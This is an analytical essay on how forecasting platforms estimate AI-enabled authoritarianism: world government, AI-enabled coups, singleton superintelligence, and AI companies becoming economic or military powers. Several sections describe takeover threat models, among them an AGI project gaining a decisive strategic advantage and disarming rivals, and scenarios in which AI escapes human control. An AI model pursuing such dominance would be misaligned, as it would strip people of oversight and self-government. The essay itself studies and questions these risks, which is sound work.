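# Crowd forecasts of AI-enabled authoritarianism and concentrated control

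## How forecasting platforms turn a fear into a number

A forecasting platform is a website that collects many people's probabilities for stated future events and scores them once the outcome is known. Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are among the best known. Their users forecast elections, wars, interest rates and the effects of artificial intelligence. Some questions concern political control, such as whether one government will come to rule most of the world, whether an AI company will become a military power, or whether an established democracy will turn into a dictatorship. Hardly any cover both AI and tyranny. Anyone who wants the crowd's view of AI-enabled authoritarianism therefore has to piece it together from narrower questions, many of which don't mention AI.

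### Three outcomes that need not come together

Talk of AI and tyranny tends to run three outcomes together: global totalitarianism, AI-enabled coups and dominance by a single actor.

Global totalitarianism is totalitarian rule over most of humanity. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, defines totalitarianism by the "complete, enforced subservience of the entire populace to the state". It uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for such a regime that lasts for centuries or longer. It thinks a regime could become global through force or the threat of it, or by capturing a great power or some future world government. The economist Bryan Caplan considered movement towards world government the great political danger. Writing on Econlib in 2005, he argued that totalitarian states with free neighbours must either expose their future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall behind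 their rivals. A world government would avoid this choice because it would have no neighbours.

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power by relying on advanced AI in place of human supporters. *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger mainly within a single country.

Dominance by a single actor means one state, company or AI system becomes stronger than everyone who might check it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

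Widespread totalitarianism, an AI-enabled coup and an overwhelming military lead could each happen without the other two. Existing governments could tighten their control until most people lived under totalitarian rule, without a coup and without any one government dominating the others. A president could use loyal AI systems to seize power in a moderately powerful country while its neighbours stayed free and the balance of power between states barely changed. A country could also build an overwhelming military lead through lawful spending without restricting anyone's rights.

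### What the platforms ask

The evidence that so few questions combine AI and tyranny is uneven. For Metaculus, it includes the site's search results for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) on 26 October 2026. The other Metaculus questions and all the Manifold ones were found one at a time through web searches. The current listings of Polymarket, Kalshi, Good Judgment Open (a public crowd-forecasting site) and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (run by an American think tank) were not checked, so they could well include a question that combines the two.

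The Metaculus results list 22 questions, including an unrelated one about Italian gas storage. Most concern when AGI will arrive, who will build it, and how employment, growth, inequality and mortality will have changed five years later. One asks whether humans will be extinct by then. None mentions a coup, a dictatorship or the loss of political rights. Participation also varies widely. About 1,900 people had forecast the date of the first general AI system, while 28 had forecast the American employment rate five years after AGI.

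A few questions elsewhere do connect AI with control. *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*, posted on Metaculus by will_aldred (2024), had drawn 59 forecasters by November 2025. Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, with 18 traders in April 2025, is about a single AI system more powerful than any one government. Both could resolve Yes without anyone being oppressed. The question closest to AI-enabled tyranny is about whether AI will have concentrated power or wealth, and a Manifold user copied it from a list by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. In a copy from March 2026, the creator's example of a Yes is a world where everyone is richer but under mass surveillance, and a few people have all the power. But a large enough concentration of wealth would also count, even with no change in who governs, so the market's price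 is not a forecast of tyranny.

Questions about political control mostly leave out AI, and some have only about 15 participants. Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* had 145 forecasters in December 2024, and it could resolve yes under a perfectly democratic government. Arkhos' *Will the Communist Party of China continuously control the Chinese government* has the same horizon but covers a single ruling party, and it had 23 forecasters in December 2024. Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* looks to 2040 and had 27 forecasters in January 2025. Manifold's *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?*, a copy of a Metaculus question, had 14 traders in November 2025. Manifold also has two questions on coups, *Will elements of the Trump administration attempt a coup* (15 traders, April 2026) and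 *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* (49 traders, July 2025).

One can't calculate the chance of an American dictatorship made possible by AI from these questions. That would require multiplying the chance of any American dictatorship by the share of cases in which AI made it possible, and none of the questions provides that share.

### Writing, closing and resolving a question

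Forecasts about a vague fear can't be scored, so forecasting platforms first turn the fear into conditions that somebody can check. This step is called operationalization. For example, in its guidance for question writers (as of October 2025), Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and prefers a question about the US score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050.

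A fear usually loses some of its meaning when a platform turns it into a forecasting question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power. Under the market's rules, he would count as out if something "prevented" him from fulfilling his duties. Read strictly, that could include a brief delay that made him miss one meeting.

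On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the proposals. Once a question opens, people enter probabilities and can revise them as often as they like until it closes. An administrator later rules on the outcome, and this ruling is called the resolution. The publication, index or person whose report decides it is called the resolution source.

Metaculus' *Will the Coup-o-meter enter "Attempted Coup" or "Coup" territory* (2020) opened on 21 November 2020 and closed on 1 January 2021, with 96 forecasters and a combined forecast of 9%. It resolved Yes on 6 January, the day a crowd stormed the US Capitol. That result alone doesn't make 9% a bad forecast, since things with a 9% chance happen about one time in eleven. Forecasters were also predicting the Coup-o-meter's reading, which depended on the judgment of the people who ran it. A forecaster who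 expected no real coup should still have given a higher probability if they thought those people would be quick to see one than if they thought they would be slow.

Some questions never resolve to Yes or No. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. It annuls a question, ruling that it has no valid answer, when the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed. Nobody receives a score in either case. Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, and Metaculus routinely annuls them when the condition is not met.

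Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%. They also had an expert check 100 questions written by their AI system. Three needed annulment because the data were unavailable, in one case due to a US government shutdown that had halted data collection. When a data source is no longer available, Metaculus administrators try to find an equivalent. For the questions they consider most important, they can name a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide. Both remedies depend on someone being free to rule honestly, which some of the outcomes being forecast could prevent.

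### Points, play money, real money and panels

Metaculus asks people for probabilities directly and rewards them with points and rankings, plus cash prizes in some tournaments. It combines their forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In an example from the Metaculus guide, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction starts at 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins at 20%, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws, although nobody has changed their mind. On a question with 23 forecasters, one departure matters less, but a handful of new arrivals can still move the median.

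Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money called mana, and new users start with 1,000 free. Traders buy shares that pay 1 mana if the event happens. Someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance and sees a share priced at 0.50 expects to gain 0.10 on each share, and their buying pushes the price up. People therefore read the market price as a probability. Whoever created the market resolves it and may use their own judgement. Moderators can cancel a market and return the traders' mana, and in exceptional cases they can overturn a creator's ruling. A market about the year 2100 will very probably need Manifold's guidelines for inactive creators, which apply when the creator has not bet, commented or made a market in the past two weeks.

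Polymarket and Kalshi both trade in real money but differ in who decides outcomes. Under Polymarket's rules of late 2026, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. A second dispute sends the matter to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. Kalshi decides outcomes itself, based on the contract's terms and the source they specify, according to its *Market Outcomes*. *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, from the trade site DeFi Rate, reports that Kalshi can also settle a market at its last traded price if it deems the outcome unresolvable, so the payout would depend on traders' last estimate rather than on what happened.

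Market prices are also less reliable when the payoff is years away. The discussion around *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US* includes the example of a market at 5% that a trader thinks should be at 1%. To push the price down, she must tie up 95 cents for perhaps four years to win 5 cents. Even if she is right about the odds, her expected return is about 1% a year, and she could probably earn more from safe interest elsewhere. Small probabilities therefore tend to stay too high on long-dated markets, and large ones too low. Manifold reduces the problem somewhat by lending traders mana against their positions. Metaculus forecasters don't tie up any money, so their forecasts don't have this distortion.

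The Forecasting Research Institute recruits panels, typically of subject experts and superforecasters, and compares the groups' answers. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for an unusually accurate record on earlier, mostly short-range questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, reported that the forecasting company Good Judgment draws its Superforecasters from the top 2% of participants on Good Judgment Open. An advantage of using a panel is knowing who answered. It is much less certain that skill at predicting next year's events carries over to predictions about the end of the century.

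### Why honest reporting pays

A scoring rule converts a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, the standard example, is a penalty:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that a coup has a 20% chance. If she reports 20%, she expects a penalty of 0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16. If she plays the danger down to 5%, the expected penalty rises to 0.1825, and if she plays it up to 40%, it rises to 0.20. In general, someone who believes q and reports r expects a penalty of

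q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

She can do nothing about q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The rest disappears only when r equals q.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose her score were the probability she had given to whatever happened. Her expected score would be 0.2r + 0.8(1 − r), which is highest at r = 0, so she would do best to report a zero chance of a coup. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with the roll of a die.

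Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This rule is also proper, and it is far harsher on confident mistakes. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. The community's score on the Coup-o-meter question was −208.6, on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Metaculus also limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a forecaster who puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in ten thousand cannot enter that probability.

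A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but the gain from a more accurate forecast can be tiny. Suppose the crowd stands at 5% and one forecaster knows that the event will not happen. Her Brier score will beat the crowd's by no more than 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tend to have an average advantage of 0.05 or more, so on a platform that ranked people by that average, a good forecaster would do better to skip the question. Adding up scores instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip, but still leaves little reason to work hard on the answer. The Metaculus questions on a single world government and on an AI company as a military power both stood at 6% in the copies of December 2024 and November 2025, close to the 5% in this example.

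Forecasters' track records are of limited help in judging these forecasts. Bosse and colleagues found that about 30% of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions resolve Yes, so forecasters have built their track records largely on events far more ordinary than a global dictatorship. They add that it takes outcomes from many questions even to distinguish a well-calibrated 70% from a poorly calibrated 60%. A question about whether something will happen by 2100 may resolve Yes early, but it generally can't resolve No until 2100.

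## Will one government or one AI control the world?

Metaculus' question on world government comes closest to a plain forecast of global control. Forecasters estimate the chance that one government will govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100. The community prediction was 6% in both October and December 2024. In December, the question had 145 forecasters, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 2% to 16.7%. By September 2025, the prediction was 7%, with 147 forecasters, according to a sidebar to Metaculus' *Will there be a city on Earth with a population of over 100 million* (2018).

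The one-point rise means very little. It could have come from two new forecasters, a few existing ones changing their minds, or rounding, since 6.4% and 6.6% appear as 6% and 7%. The spread of forecasts is more informative. A quarter were at 16.7% or above and a quarter were at 2% or below, so the highest quarter were at least eight times the lowest.

### What the 80% threshold demands

India and China each have between a sixth and a fifth of the world's people. A government that ruled everyone outside China would exceed 80% of the population by only a few points, and one that left out both countries would fall well short. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so at today's shares no government could reach 80% of the economy without it. These shares will shift by 2100, but a Yes probably requires nearly all the large powers to merge or submit.

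Advanced AI could let a government meet one half of the threshold without the other. If one country's AI systems came to produce nearly everything, its government would pass the economic test while ruling perhaps 4% of the world's population. On a plain reading, the question would then resolve No, however completely that country dominated the others.

The question would also resolve No if one country dominated others that remained nominally independent. Palladium's *The First World Government* (2024) gives the example of Iceland, which has no standing army. From 1951 to 2006 the United States ran the force responsible for defending it, and by many estimates 2% to 5% of Iceland's GDP went into providing services to the American base. The article compares this to Rome's dealings with its protectorates. The United States was far from running Iceland, where people still elected their own government.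 But a hegemon could go much further, choosing other countries' leaders and dictating their laws while leaving them nominally independent.

### World government without tyranny

A democratic world federation would count towards a Yes on the Metaculus question just as a dictatorship would. *The Universal Republic*, by Koenig-Archibugi, examines whether a democratic world state is a feasible and desirable answer to problems such as climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. A forecaster who came to expect such a state would have to raise their probability of a Yes, even if they expected no one to lose the right to vote.

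Caplan's worry about world government is compatible with this. A world government need not be tyrannical, but if he is right about the effect of free neighbours, a tyranny that took control of one would probably last longer. On Econlib, he also saw great danger in any technology that helped such a regime solve the problem of succession.

It helps to write this out. Let G be a single government over 80% of the world and T be lasting global totalitarianism. Then

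P(T) = P(G) × P(T | G) + P(not G) × P(T | not G)

Metaculus forecasters supply only P(G), the chance of a single world government, which they put at about 7%. If, for illustration, one in five such governments became a lasting tyranny, the first term would be 1.4%. If global totalitarianism also had a 2% chance of arising when no single government formed, through a bloc of similar regimes or a hegemon with client states, the second term would be larger, at about 1.9%. The 7% is therefore an upper limit only on the chance of global totalitarianism through a single world government.

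The question also doesn't specify how long the government must last. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, a regime would have to dominate "a substantial fraction of the world" and then entrench itself, which would take several unlikely steps. The Metaculus question sets a much higher threshold, 80%, but doesn't seem to require entrenchment. A government that reached 80% in 2090 and collapsed five years later would apparently count.

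### How an AI project could become a government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. The note assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably follow the instructions they choose. By default, the project's governing board would make the final decision about those instructions. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the board would control systems that nobody else could match. The project might then automate 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm its rivals without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. At that point it would have a decisive strategic advantage.

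Forethought calls this speculative and says its likelihood depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is. Other actors could also step in. A government has more force than a company on its territory and can take the company over once it sees what is happening. Foreign powers could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the leading country shared its AI. A consortium of governments would be harder to stop because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer rivals.

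Yet Forethought favours a consortium, at least in this scenario, because it thinks the other members could oppose a government that turned authoritarian. So the arrangement it thinks would reduce the risk of autocracy is also the one most likely to become a world government. Using the chance of world government as a stand-in for the chance of tyranny would therefore make the consortium look like the most dangerous option.

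Forethought would also prefer a coalition of democracies to a project run by all countries. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join such a coalition, the figure was 31%. Forethought adds that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters widens representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. It proposes offering the people left out a share of the benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but they would still depend on the goodwill of a power they hadn't elected. Because the coalition would formally govern only its own citizens, the Metaculus question could well resolve No.

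### The 2020 poll on decisive strategic advantage

In November 2020, an online forum where AI safety is a regular topic asked its users whether a single AGI, or a single AGI project, would achieve a decisive strategic advantage. The poll used Bostrom's definition of decisive strategic advantage and defined AGI as one unified system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

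The question is whether a project could take over the world, so the answer would be Yes whether the project then handed its power back or became a dictatorship. An observer might not be able to tell an unused decisive advantage from an ordinary large lead. The question had no deadline and nobody assigned to judge the outcome, and a No could never be final because a later project might still succeed.

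The answers are best read as opinions. Users clicked on a scale to record a probability and could see who had answered what, and one admitted that it took effort not to follow the others. In discussion of a neighbouring question, on whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, people reported answers ranging from about 40% to 85%. One participant calculated that three of their answers implied 47.6% for a fourth, where their intuition had been 41%. Another admitted to answering quickly and intuitively. People on scored platforms make the same mistakes, but they risk losing points for them.

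### One superintelligence ahead of every government

A singleton is a single top-level decision-maker for the whole world, and it could be a government or an AI. The Manifold user Isaac King has a market, closing in 2300, on whether there will be only one superintelligence for long enough that it becomes more powerful than any single government. King took the question from a list of predictions by the researcher Jacy Anthis, and will resolve it by his own judgement, with clarifications from Anthis.

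Anthis clarified that the market resolves Yes if a superintelligence surpasses every individual government before another superintelligence is created. One trader objected that AI might become superhuman in different fields at different times, so several specialised superintelligences would exist before any general one. Anthis replied that only general systems count, since otherwise the question would need all sorts of exceptions for today's AI.

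The threshold is lower than the word "singleton" suggests. An AI stronger than the United States but weaker than the United States and China combined would meet it, and so would one that lost its lead a week later. It is unclear how King would rule if a government owned the AI and used it as a tool, because the AI and the government would be hard to compare.

In December 2025, the price on Manifold was 64% with 18 traders, both unchanged from Manifold's April copy. Total trading came to 321 mana, about a third of what a new user gets for free. The market pays out in 2300 and nobody has traded on it for eight months, so the price is weak evidence of anything beyond what a few people thought when they traded.

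A similar Metaculus question, *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), has more forecasters and resolves earlier, in 2050. It contrasts a singleton with a multipolar world. The forecast stood at 50% in October 2024 and again in February 2025, with 54 forecasters and the middle half of their forecasts between 17% and 74%. By November 2025 it was 33%, with 59 forecasters. The 17-point fall is too big to be due to rounding, but when forecasters disagree this much, a few people can move the median a long way.

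Even a 33% chance of a singleton is hard to reconcile with a 7% chance of a world government. If the 33% is conditional on transformative AI arriving, and every singleton would also be a government ruling 80% of the world, the two forecasts are consistent only if transformative AI has at most a 21% chance of arriving in time (0.07 ÷ 0.33). Forecasters may well think that a singleton needn't formally govern anyone. The forecasts may also differ because two small and different groups of people simply disagree.

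### Five AI futures

In the Manifold market *Which AI future will we get?*, created by the user tailcalled, traders divide their probability among five outcomes. The outcomes come from *Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, which doesn't assign them probabilities. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. In Futurama, AI remains a tool and brings great advances. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology leads to a much worse result. In Singularia, autonomous AI systems treat humans as benevolent gods would, and in Paperclipalypse they cause human extinction.

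A twin market, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, has fuller definitions. Its AI-Dystopia includes much more surveillance by governments and companies, huge job losses that enrich a tiny elite, and the loss of people's ability to refuse or subvert orders. Losing that ability is close to what makes an AI-enabled coup possible, but the definition is broad enough that a century of serious harm to workers might meet it without any dictator. Metaculus users forecast the same five outcomes in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which resolves in 2050, a century before the two markets.

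| Question and date of copy | Participants | Fizzle | Futurama | Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tailcalled's market, Manifold, September 2024 | 44 | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| tailcalled's market, Manifold, January 2025 | 51 | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| tailcalled's market, Manifold, probably early 2025 | 55 | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% |
| tailcalled's market, Manifold, May 2025 | 69 | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% |
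| Twin market, Manifold, April 2025 | 73 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7% |
| Twin market, Manifold, December 2025 | 77 | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% |
| Five worlds, Metaculus, February 2025 | 220 | 12% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

The price of AI-Dystopia on tailcalled's market fell from 31% to 9%, rose to 18% and fell back to 9% in under a year. These swings are weak evidence of a reaction to news, because small trades can move the market's prices a lot. Between the copies of the market with 51 and 55 traders, AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% on about 350 mana of trading, an amount a single new user could have spent.

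The probabilities of Singularia and Paperclipalypse add up to the chance that AI systems end up beyond human control, whether they are kind or lethal. On tailcalled's market, this sum stayed between 43% and 49% while the two probabilities swung widely. It was 50% and then 45% on the twin market, and 38% on Metaculus. Traders seem to have been more settled on whether humans would lose control than on how the AI systems would then behave, though a few snapshots of such small markets can't establish that. The sums also don't give the chance of rule by one AI, since both scenarios allow for many.

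Metaculus forecasters gave AI-Dystopia more than twice the probability it had on the twin market. The earlier Metaculus deadline could explain some of the gap. Aaronson and Barak noted that humanity could move from one world to another, so a dystopia in 2050 might have given way to something else by 2150. But one trader on the twin market called dystopia the most likely stable outcome with mid-level AI, because a dictatorship could have an AI rule on its behalf forever. If that is right, the later deadline should make AI-Dystopia more likely.

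The rules for resolving tailcalled's market make its prices even less reliable as forecasts. Tailcalled describes it as "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide to the ruling, departing from them if they look mistaken or manipulated. Someone who believes that dystopia has a 30% chance then has little reason to buy at 9% if they expect other traders to keep the price there. Traders profit by guessing where the price will end up. Moderators will resolve the twin market according to their own opinions, but not until 2150. When someone asked what the point of betting Yes was, one trader in that market answered that the perceived probability would rise.

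A commenter on tailcalled's market raised a more basic problem: "If we get ai dystopia, this market will be forced to resolve as singularia". The comment is a joke, but a regime with that much surveillance could force the market to resolve to Singularia, the scenario with benevolent gods. A trader who foresaw this would buy Singularia because they feared AI-Dystopia.

| Question | Actor | Threshold | Deadline | Resolver | Latest number |
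|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World government, Metaculus | One government | Governs 80% of population and economy | 2100 | Metaculus administrators | 7% (147 forecasters, September 2025) |
| Decisive strategic advantage, 2020 forum poll | One AGI or AGI project | Able to achieve complete world domination | None | None | Individual opinions only |
| Singleton, Manifold | One superintelligence | More powerful than any single government before a rival exists | 2300 | Isaac King | 64% (18 traders, December 2025) |
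| AI futures, Manifold | Varies by outcome | Closest of five described worlds | 2150 | tailcalled | AI-Dystopia 9%, Singularia 19% (69 traders, May 2025) |

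## What the world looks like five years after AGI

Forecasts for 2100 or 2300 leave plenty of time for events unrelated to AI to affect the outcome. A Metaculus series from July 2024 instead covers the state of the world five years after AGI arrives, including how much power AI companies hold and how much democracy is left.

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) opened with 33 questions and no prize money. By July 2026, Metaculus listed 31 questions in the series. They cover topics such as extreme poverty, nuclear deterrence, and whether a "long reflection" (a period in which humanity thinks carefully before settling its future) is underway. Will Aldred, who then worked at Metaculus, announced the series as a "focus week" in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. He complained that the leaders of AGI companies talk readily about scientific advances but seem deliberately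 vague about how much power their companies would hold.

Aldred advised readers to defer to the crowd on short-range geopolitical questions, but to examine the forecasters' reasoning on certain long-range ones before giving the numbers much weight. He took seriously Nuño Sempere's doubts about how well even excellent forecasters handle such long-range questions, so he asked participants to explain their reasoning in comments. By November 2025, the question on AI companies as military powers had 20 comments and the question on democracy had none.

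### If AGI arrives and humans survive it

Unless a question in the series says otherwise, forecasters assume that AGI does not cause human extinction. A forecast of 6% that an AI company will be a military power is therefore an estimate of

P(military power | AGI arrives and humans survive it)

It covers only futures that meet both conditions. Anyone who wants the overall chance also has to multiply by the chance of each condition.

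The condition that humans survive makes little difference to the typical Metaculus forecaster's estimate. The median for will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) was 2% among 142 forecasters in October 2025, and Metaculus showed 1% with 168 forecasters in October 2026. Excluding a 1% chance of extinction can change a 6% forecast by only about one percentage point.

Aldred put the chance of doom at around 60%, so the condition that humans survive rules out most of what he expected to happen. It could also change the relative likelihood of the remaining futures. Suppose a forecaster thinks that one company has a one-in-three chance of pulling far ahead, and that humanity dies out in 30% of those futures but in 75% of the futures where several companies race. The overall chance of extinction is then 60%, the same as Aldred's. Among the futures in which humans survive,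 however, one company is far ahead in 58%, up from 33%. A pessimist who thought racing was the main danger should therefore give a much higher answer to a question about company power than an optimist with the same view of the industry, while a pessimist who thought a single dominant company was the main danger should give a lower one.

The questions on company power and democracy may also resolve too early to cover the five years after AGI. They are due to close and resolve on 1 January 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by the end of 2030. In October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The crowd gave AGI only slightly better than even odds of arriving in time. The odds were worse in March 2026, when the median was September 2032, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's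 *Metaculus AGI Question*.

The introduction to the series gives no rule for a late AGI. The 2036 date may be a placeholder that administrators will move, but they could also annul the questions or resolve them No, and the right forecast depends on which they do. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI company a 10% chance of becoming a military power if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 4% chance if it arrives later, and thinks the two timings are equally likely. She should answer 7% if she expects Metaculus to move the date and 5% if she expects a No. If she expects an annulment, she should answer 10%, because the question would count only if AGI arrived by 2030. The gap between 5% and 10% is larger than the changes in the crowd's forecast so far.

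### What counts as AGI

To meet the criteria of Metaculus' main question on general AI, a single software system must pass several tests. It must pass as human in a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. With suitable robotic hardware, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from human-readable instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many fields.

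A system could pass these tests without being able to run a company, let alone an army. If the five years start with such a system, the world at the end of them might look fairly familiar. Under a stricter definition, such as the ability to do nearly all paid work, the five years would start later, when the leading developer was already much more powerful, so forecasters should give a higher chance of company dominance. Some forecasters may also answer based on what they associate with the word "AGI", without checking the tests.

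The definition of AGI affects how long superintelligence would have existed by the five-year mark. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for a "weakly general" AI, which has to meet easier tests, was September 2027. Forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after that, or January 2030, though medians from different questions don't strictly add up, and the middle half of the forecasts for that gap ran from 8 months to nearly 10 years. Taken at face value, Metaculus' dates put the five-year mark less than three years after superintelligence if AGI means weakly general AI, and almost six years after it if AGI means the kind that has to meet harder tests. A company in control of a superintelligence could do much more in six years than in three.

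### AI companies as economic and military powers

Two questions in the series concern the power of a single company: Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) and will_aldred's question on whether an AI company will be a military power.

| Question | Date of copy | Forecasters | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominates the world economy | October 2024 | 32 | 7% | – |
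| Dominates the world economy | December 2024 | 54 | 7% | 2% to 16% |
| Dominates the world economy | July 2025 | 58 | 3% | 1% to 14% |
| Dominates the world economy | November 2025 | 70 | 6% | – |
| Is a military power | January 2025 | 55 | 10% | 5% to 26% |
| Is a military power | November 2025 | 59 | 6% | – |

How startling the 6% figure for economic dominance is depends on what share of world GDP a company must earn to "dominate". 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company now earns as much as 1%. To reach a 10% threshold, a company would need more than ten times the share of any company today, and to reach 50% it would need more than fifty times.

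The rest of the series suggests that the higher threshold, half of world output, would be very hard to reach. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that the world economy would grow by about 7.4% a year after AGI, which would make it 43% larger after five years. If one company captured all of that growth and nobody else lost anything, it would have 30% of world output. To pass half, it would have to take over business that other companies do today, or the economy would have to grow much faster than the median forecast. However, only 35 people had answered the growth question, and a forecaster who expects one company to dominate may well expect much faster growth too.

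AI companies' recent growth makes the lower line look less remote. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, a 47-fold increase since early 2025. That is about 0.04% of world output, and another 47-fold increase would bring it to about 2%. However, revenue overstates a company's share of GDP because it includes what the company pays its suppliers. Fast growth also doesn't guarantee profits. Fortune cited internal OpenAI documents that project $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029.

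In each period for which both forecasts exist, forecasters gave a company at least as high a chance of becoming a military power as of dominating the world economy, even though military power requires more than money. A company whose AI systems ran the logistics and targeting of every large army would matter enormously in a war, but it might not command any forces itself. If it tried to build or take control of weapons, its home government would have strong reasons to stop it. The forecasts may be higher for military power because a company could be one of several military powers, while only one company can dominate the world economy.

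The median also obscures a minority of forecasters who are far more worried. In October 2024, the mean forecast on Metaculus for economic dominance was 14.1%, twice the median. The mean would be the natural way to combine the probabilities if one trusted all 32 forecasters equally.

### Whether a change of four points means anything

The forecast for military power fell from 10% to 6% while the number of forecasters rose from 55 to 59. In the January copy, about 14 people were at or below 5%, and another 14 were between 5% and 10%. If the second group was evenly spread, about 17 people in total were at 6% or lower. For the median of 59 forecasts to be 6%, about 30 had to be at or below that level. So even if all four newcomers gave very low forecasts, roughly nine of the original forecasters also had to lower theirs to 6% or less. Fewer might have been enough because Metaculus gives recent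 forecasts more weight.

This means that a few people probably did change their minds, but it doesn't show that informed opinion in general moved. One way to test that is to treat the 55 forecasters as a random sample of everyone who might have answered. The 95% confidence interval for the median then runs from about the 21st-lowest forecast to the 35th-lowest, or roughly 7% to 17%. November's 6% is just outside this range, but it has its own margin of error, so a fall of this size could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the forecasters are volunteers who chose the question.

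The forecast for economic dominance shows how quickly such a change can reverse. It fell from 7% to 3% and was back at 6% four months after Metaculus' July copy. Twelve people joined in those four months. If nobody else had revised their forecast, about ten of the twelve would have had to be above 6%, which is possible but unlikely. The numbers support the claim that most of these forecasters thought either outcome unlikely and about a quarter gave it a chance of 14% or more. They are not enough to conclude that people became less worried about AI companies in early 2025 and more worried in the autumn.

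All these forecasts were also made before 2026. Between March and October of that year, the median predicted date for AGI moved almost two years earlier. Forecasters who now expect AGI sooner might have changed their views on who will control it.

### What the democracy figure measures

In November 2025, the Metaculus estimate for will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024) was 13%, with 36 forecasters. Metaculus labels this figure an estimate, not a chance, so it doesn't mean that democracy has a 13% chance of surviving. If it means that only 13% of people will live under any kind of democracy, it would be a forecast of collapse. For comparison, Metaculus's estimate of the fraction of people who will live in a democracy in 2040 was 52.5% in October 2025.

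The 13.2% figure is most likely the share of the world's population living in liberal democracies, a narrower group of countries that combine elections with strong legal limits on the government. Metaculus' *How many people will be living in liberal democracies in the world* resolved at 1.05 billion for 2023, about 13% of humanity. Forecasts for later years also fit this reading. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected 8.79 billion biological humans five years after AGI, and 13.2% of that is 1.16 billion. On a separate question that doesn't mention AGI, they expected 1.15 billion people to be living in liberal democracies in 2032.

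If this is the right unit, the median forecaster expects AGI to make almost no difference to the reach of liberal democracy. But the forecasts vary widely. In October 2025, the middle half ran from 8.5% to 27.2%, or from about 750 million people to 2.4 billion. In an earlier copy of the question with 31 forecasters, Metaculus showed a wider range, from 8.1 to 33.7, with a median of 13.5. Many forecasters evidently thought AGI could help liberal democracy spread.

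A change in one country could bring the share close to the lower end of the middle half. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if it alone stopped counting as a liberal democracy, the share would fall from 13% to about 9%. That could happen without AI. *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates countries' political systems, finds that democracy for the average person in the world is back at its 1978 level. It also finds that democracy for the average person in Western Europe and North America is at its lowest in over 50 years, mainly because of changes in the United States. A low share five years after AGI would therefore be weak evidence that AGI had caused the decline.

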